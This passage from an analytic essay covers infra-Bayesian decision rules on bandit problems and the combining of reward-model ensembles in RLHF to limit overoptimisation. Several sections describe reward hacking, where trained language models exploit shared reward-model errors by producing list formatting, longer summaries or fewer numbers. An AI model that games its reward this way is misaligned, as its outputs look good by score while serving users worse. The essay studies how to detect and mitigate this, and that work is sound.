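The other main experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may also be safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is a trap that sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gives equal weight to the two possible positions of the 0.7 arm, but takes an unweighted union of the safe and risky worlds. Aryal and colleagues compared it with greedy Bayesian agents, which always pull the arm with the highest expected reward.

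| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 on risky | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

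These figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Pulling that arm then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3. So in the typical risky run, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the trapped arm once, learns which arm gives a reward more often, and avoids that arm from then on. The Bayesian with the wrong prior apparently keeps pulling the trapped arm until a catastrophe makes it switch. An agent that did this would suffer a catastrophe in about 63 per cent of runs, close to the reported 65 per cent.

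Thompson sampling did not solve the problem for the Bayesian agents. An agent using this method draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. With the wrong prior, the agents that used it had a catastrophe rate of 0.645 and a median regret of 595.2.

The experiment therefore shows that the infra-Bayesian agent can match a Bayesian with the right prior without needing that prior, and that a badly wrong prior can greatly reduce reward. It is weaker evidence for worst-case evaluation, because a Bayesian can avoid the trap even with a prior that is far from right. In a safe world, the higher-reward arm yields 0.4 more per pull than the other arm, but in a risky world it yields 9.6 less. A greedy Bayesian avoids that arm whenever it assigns a risky world a probability above 4 per cent. An agent that started at 10 or 50 per cent would have acted almost exactly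 like the infra-Bayesian agent, but Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 1 and 99 per cent.

The test also leaves out the problem that motivates infra-Bayesianism, which is that the true world may not be among the agent's hypotheses. In this test, it always is, so the Bayesian fails because its weights are wrong. Aryal and colleagues also did not include a maxmin agent that updates each prior separately, so we can't tell whether the offset affected the results.

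In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The highest regret possible in a safe world is 40, so the infra-Bayesian agent is pulling the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. It cannot discover its mistake because that arm behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds. The Bayesian agent's low median does not reflect the one world in a hundred where the trap is real. Its regret averages about 610 in those worlds, but this adds only about 6 to its overall average, so it still does much better than the infra-Bayesian agent.

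Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a transparent box containing $1. When the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, taking only the opaque box is better, and the agent does so. But it knows the payoffs and the accuracy, so it has nothing to learn and no worst case to consider. The problem tests the choice among whole policies, and an agent with a single prior would do equally well if it evaluated policies in the same way.

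### Regret bounds with a weaker benchmark

Aryal and colleagues concede that their agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Theorists have proved better bounds for other algorithms, partly by measuring regret against a lower standard. In Kosoy's framework, each arm has a set of possible outcome distributions, and nature picks one from the set in every round, in a way that may depend on the whole history. The agent doesn't know which set belongs to which arm. Its regret after N rounds is

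N × (the highest worst-case expected reward of any arm) − (the agent's expected total reward)

where nature makes the second term as low as the sets allow. On the interval bandit, the benchmark is 0.4 per round. Always pulling arm 2 therefore has no regret at all, even though it can earn 0.3 less per round than the better arm. Kosoy describes this weaker notion of regret as the price of assuming less about the world.

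One of her examples is a system that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but they switch unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. As in Ellsberg's urn, the total is fixed and the split is unknown, but here the agent must also learn the total.

Her algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each hypothesis. It starts with all the hypotheses, picks the one with the highest worst-case reward, and pulls the best arm for that hypothesis until it has enough data to narrow the list. She proves that its regret grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. If hypotheses that recommend different arms are clearly separated, its regret grows only like the logarithm of N. The proofs rest on four assumptions:

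- Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of an arm.
- These restrictions are linear equations, such as a fixed total.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply.
- A finite list of unknown parameters determines the equations, and they are linear in those parameters.

The second assumption excludes many natural hypotheses. Kosoy gives a family of problems with arms in D dimensions where, in the limiting case, inequalities replace the equations. Regret then grows at least as fast as N to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1), which is N^0.9 for D = 21. She also reports that simple problems often have poor bounds when each hypothesis is an inequality on the average reward. This limitation matters because the most obvious way to be cautious about an arm is to assume only a lower bound on its average reward.

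Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, remove the linear structure. Their models can assign any closed convex set of outcome distributions to each action. They bound regret by a quantity that measures how well an agent can trade immediate reward against information. A good way of choosing actions should either earn close to the benchmark or produce data that distinguish the remaining models. They apply this approach to robust Markov decision processes that the agent has to learn by acting in them. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, regret is at most of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. This bound grows like √T, whereas the previous best bound grew like T^(2/3). The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order √T is an open question.

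All these guarantees still require at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be true, meaning that nature always chooses from the sets that hypothesis allows. This requirement is much weaker than realizability.

### Pessimism and traps

Appel and Kosoy respond to the objection that such an agent will be far too cautious in a world that isn't hostile. They argue that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis will also exploit a friendly world, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If arm 1 of the interval bandit always has a chance of 0.7, the hypotheses that its chance is at least 0.3 and that it is at least 0.6 are both true. The agent's average reward must approach or exceed the highest worst-case value among the true hypotheses on its list, so if both of these are on the list, it must eventually average about 0.6 or more. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built failed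 to learn because it had only one hypothesis, which allowed every combination of probabilities in every round.

This answer is convincing when mistakes do little harm, but much less so for the trap bandit. Safe and risky worlds differ only in what happens when the agent pulls the higher-reward arm. An agent that does well in safe worlds has to pull that arm often, so in a risky world it will keep pulling it until a catastrophe reveals the trap. No learning method can avoid this within 100 pulls.

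The bounds don't protect the agent over such a short run either. Appel and Kosoy assume rewards between 0 and 1, and rescaling the trap bandit's rewards to fit shrinks the difference between the two arms in a safe world from 0.4 to 0.0004. An average shortfall of 1/√N falls below that only after about six million rounds, even ignoring the constants in the bound.

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the trap because its designers combined the safe and risky worlds without weights. With weights, it would have been an ordinary Bayesian. Infra-Bayesianism does not resolve Soares's complaint that there is no principled way to decide which ignorance to treat as hostile, because it allows both kinds of combination and the designer has to choose between them. In the trap bandit, that choice should depend on whether the chance of a risky world could plausibly be above 4 per cent, which is itself a judgement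 about probability.

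## Training on reward models that disagree

In the bandit experiments, the agent observed its reward after every pull. Language model developers usually have to estimate the reward, because nobody has a formula for how good an answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The reward model gives each response a score. If two responses score r and r′, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(r′ − r)), so a lead of 1 means a probability of 73 per cent. The developers then use the scores as the language model's reward.

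There are two common ways to do this. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the language model in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which reduces the score in proportion to the relative entropy of the trained model from the original one.

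Both methods favour responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose a reward model is fairly accurate but gives a huge score to one worthless response in a thousand. Ten samples include such a response about 1 per cent of the time, and a thousand samples about 63 per cent. As the number of samples grows, the chosen response therefore gets better at first and then worse, while its average score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

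A natural precaution is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty about the true reward.

### Three ways to combine the scores

We can treat each reward model as a possible state of the world in which its scores are the true utilities. A response is then an act, and a rule for combining scores is a decision rule. Suppose two reward models both score response g at 0, while one scores response f at 0 and the other scores it at 10.

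| Combined score | g | f | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 5 | f |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Mean minus 2 standard deviations | 0 | −5 | g |

Averaging the models' scores is expected utility with equal weight on each model. Taking the lowest score is the maxmin rule with every possible weighting in the set of priors. If no model ranks g above f, the maxmin rule never does either, although here it ranks them equally.

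The third rule subtracts k times the standard deviation, with k = 2 in this example. It rejects f even though f is at least as good as g whichever reward model is right, and much better if the second is right. The rule gives every response one number, so it has a ranking index, but it violates monotonicity.

Writing the rule as a worst case shows why. With two models, the mean minus k standard deviations is the lowest weighted average of their scores when the weights add up to one and each is between (1 − k)/2 and (1 + k)/2. If k is below 1, this is the maxmin rule with a limited set of priors. At k = 1 it is the lowest score. At k = 2 the weights run from −0.5 to 1.5. When a model's weight is negative, a higher score from it lowers the response's result, so f gets 1.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 10 = −5.

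With N models, negative weights appear once k exceeds 1/√(N − 1), a threshold that falls as the ensemble grows and is 0.5 for five models. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested a rule that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean of five models. If four models score a response 0 and the fifth scores it 10, the mean is 2 and the population standard deviation is 4. The response therefore gets −2 and loses to one that all five models score 0.

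Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, subtracted a multiple of the variance instead. With their multiple of 0.5 for best-of-n, f would get 5 − 12.5 = −7.5. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that this rule approximates Hansen and Sargent's exponential formula, which gives a response the value

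−θ log(average of e^(−score/θ))

As θ grows, this value moves from the lowest score towards the mean. Expanding it to two terms gives an approximation, the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ. With θ = 1, the exact formula gives f a value of 0.69, so f beats g. Unlike the approximation, the exact formula respects dominance and never falls below the lowest score.

The approximation is exact if the uncertainty about the reward follows a normal distribution, which allows the true reward to be far below every score in the ensemble. This suggests a defence of the spread penalty, since strong disagreement may mean that a response is unlike anything in the training data and that even the lowest score is too high. Someone who believes this does not accept that one of the reward models must be right, so in her view f no longer dominates g. But the scores themselves do not support this extra assumption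 about what disagreement indicates.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the approximation for small ensembles, which contain too little data to estimate the rest of the expansion well. They also propose setting θ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, though they grant that the two can differ. This can make the rule extremely cautious. With a coefficient of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used in some runs, the rule subtracts 50 times the variance from the mean. A response with scores of 1 and 1.4 would then get −0.8, while the exact formula would give it 1.007.

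Using the lowest score has a different technical problem. A reward model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to all its scores for a prompt would not change its predictions. The mean would still rank the responses to that prompt the same way, but the lowest score would always come from the other model, so the ensemble would be no better than a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of responses towards zero.

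### Caution about each response or about the whole policy

Coste and colleagues take the lowest score separately for each response, which is more pessimistic than judging a whole policy by its worst case. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. The first policy's answers score 10 and 0 under one reward model, and 0 and 10 under the other. A second policy's answers always score 4. The first policy averages 5 under either model, so it ranks higher when each policy is judged by its worst average. But the lowest score for each of its answers is 0, so the second policy ranks higher under Coste and colleagues' method.

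If we take the lowest score for each answer, the first policy gets 0 and the second gets 4. But the first policy averages 5 under either reward model, so its worst-case average is higher. Scoring each answer separately lets the imagined opponent switch reward models between prompts, just as a rectangular set lets it switch transition models between states, and this again removes the benefit of hedging.

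Because every response gets a fixed score, standard algorithms can use that score as an ordinary reward. But, as in robust Markov decision processes, fixed rewards cannot in general rank whole policies by their worst case.

### The ensemble studies of 2023

Coste and colleagues measured overoptimisation using a method introduced by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and labels pairs of responses. Researchers train smaller reward models on these labels, then check whether the gold score rises when the smaller models' scores do.

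The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the language model had 1.4 billion, and the small reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the scale's zero is set, so the shape of the curves is more informative. The gold score did not fall with the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty, but it eventually fell with the mean when the labels were noisy. In PPO training, the lowest-score rule and the variance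 penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 and performed significantly worse as a result.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They trained T5 reward models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, they used a larger reward model to measure how often best-of-n sampling beat the original language model. At the 3-billion scale, the win rate averaged 85.3 per cent for single reward models. It was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for one with separate pretraining, with both ensembles using the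 mean of their members' rewards.

The choice of rule for combining scores mattered less than the diversity of the models. Taking the mean was usually best or close to it, more cautious rules did slightly better for smaller models on the summarisation task, and taking the lowest score did worse overall. Since averaging over reward models is just expected utility, the evidence that ensembles help is much stronger than the evidence that ambiguity-averse rules help.

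### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

An ensemble of five is a very small sample of the reward functions that fit the data. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for a pessimistic one directly. They start from an ordinary reward model and adjust it to minimise

(average score of best-of-n responses − average score of reference responses) + β × (error in predicting the human comparisons)

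The best-of-n responses are those the current reward model would pick. A response can therefore keep a high score only if lowering that score would make the model's predictions noticeably worse. This closely resembles the variational rule, with a penalty for reward functions that fit the data badly. The worst case is for the average over all prompts, but the result is one ordinary reward model, which corresponds to the least favourable prior.

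Xu and colleagues tested the method on the Reddit task with 1-billion-parameter language and reward models. They used Qwen-2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model, to judge how often the generated summaries beat human-written ones.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic reward almost completely prevents the collapse. But the fair comparison is between the best versions of each method, which differ by only 0.6 percentage points. The gain was larger for best-of-64 sampling, where the win rate rose from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. In writing positive film reviews, their PPO method scored 98.3 per cent, against 95.0 for the best alternative. The judge for that task was the model that had labelled the training data, so its scores were the true reward by construction.

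Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adds pessimism to DPO and criticises both DPO and ordinary RLHF for treating an estimated reward as though it were exact. In its simplest example, one of two actions has a very slightly higher estimated reward, but that estimate is much less certain.

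Whether this calls for ambiguity aversion depends on what the estimates are. If each estimate is already the expected value of the true reward, maximising expected utility means choosing the first action, and only somebody who dislikes the uncertainty itself would choose the second. But raw scores usually aren't expected values. Suppose the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and two responses both score 2. If the errors in their scores have variances of 0.25 and 4, Bayes' rule gives expected qualities of 1.6 and 0.4. So a Bayesian with no aversion to ambiguity would also discount high scores that she doesn't trust.

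She and a pessimist treat low scores differently. If both responses score −2, the more certain one has an expected quality of −1.6 and the less certain one −0.4, so she prefers the less certain one. A pessimist would lower the less certain one's score further. Training mostly selects responses with high scores, where she and the pessimist agree, so a pessimistic reward's success in preventing overoptimisation is weak evidence for ambiguity aversion. The pessimistic reward may only be correcting for the highest score in a large sample usually being too high.

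### Errors that all the models share

If every reward model overrates a response by 2, the mean, the lowest score and the result of the exponential formula are all 2 too high. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation doesn't help, because the standard deviation does not change. Under each of these rules, adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the result, so none of them can remove a shared error.

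Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in all three tasks. Training for helpfulness made the assistant format about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Training on summary quality doubled the length of summaries and of the longest passage they shared with the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers. Training with individual reward models encouraged the same habits as training with ensembles. PaLM 2, a language model from another family, also detected more reward hacking than the evaluator trained on the same preference data as the ensembles.

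More caution can even make shared errors worse, because it favours responses on which the models agree:

| | True quality | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Second response | 1 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The mean picks the better response, while both cautious rules pick the one with the shared error.

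Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can help. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their mean is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, five models are as good as 1.67 independent ones, and no number of models is better than two independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real judges were about as good as 1.5 independent ones. They also prove that nobody can detect shared errors from the scores alone. If five models all score a response 6, its quality may be 6, or it may be 2 with a shared error of 4.

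In another test, a model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing answers by mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, while using the lowest score or an uncertainty penalty each gave 13. Using only the judge that Afrin and Shihab had found to be best on other problems gave 9. None of these results differed significantly from that of the mean. On average, five judges did 2.8 percentage points better than one. Only 3 per cent of the model's attempts were correct, so this is a weak test of which rule is best.

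*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that reward rose more smoothly when training used several evaluators instead of one. Accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first, but after long training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The same thing happened with a single evaluator.

Measuring uncertainty with a Bayesian reward model takes less compute than with an ensemble. The model is a single network with a probability distribution over some of its weights, so it gives each response a mean and a standard deviation. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares such models with ensembles for accuracy and for how well their confidence matches the data. The network's size and starting point had the most effect, and the paper concludes that most earlier work could have gained from starting with a network already tuned for reward modelling. This agrees with the earlier finding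 that the models matter more than the formula for combining them.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to remove one source of shared errors. Their Bayesian model builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors, so that irrelevant features such as length have less influence. They report that this substantially reduces overoptimisation and improves performance on unfamiliar data. Their method seems a better way to address shared errors than a larger penalty for disagreement. But if annotators favoured longer answers, length would help predict their choices, and a model that keeps only a few factors might well include length among them.

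### The price of more caution

The KL penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour whether or not the reward models disagree, so it can limit the damage from errors they all share. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, it raised the ordinary reward's win rate from 7.2 to 40.2 per cent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss from using an estimated reward grows as the estimate's errors grow and as the KL penalty weakens. It also proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking, but they do not eliminate it.

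However, the penalty also discourages good responses that the original model would rarely have given. With the pessimistic reward, adding it reduced the win rate from 40.8 to 36.0 per cent. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts an uncertainty estimate that should be small for typical responses and large for unusual ones. This can catch a response that every reward model overrates, but only if the response is unusual enough. It may also reject an unusual response that is better.

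Ensembles also take a lot of computing power. The most effective ones in Eisenstein and colleagues' study took the most, because every member needed its own pretraining run. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the computation prohibitive for large models that generate new responses throughout training, and proposes a single model that estimates its own uncertainty and gives uncertain samples less weight.

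The most direct way to find shared errors is to check some responses against evidence from outside the ensemble, such as the known answers to mathematics problems. Afrin and Shihab use such checks to derive a guaranteed limit on how much worse the selected response can be than the best one available. With 80 pairs of checked answers, the limit was too loose to rule anything out, and they estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.
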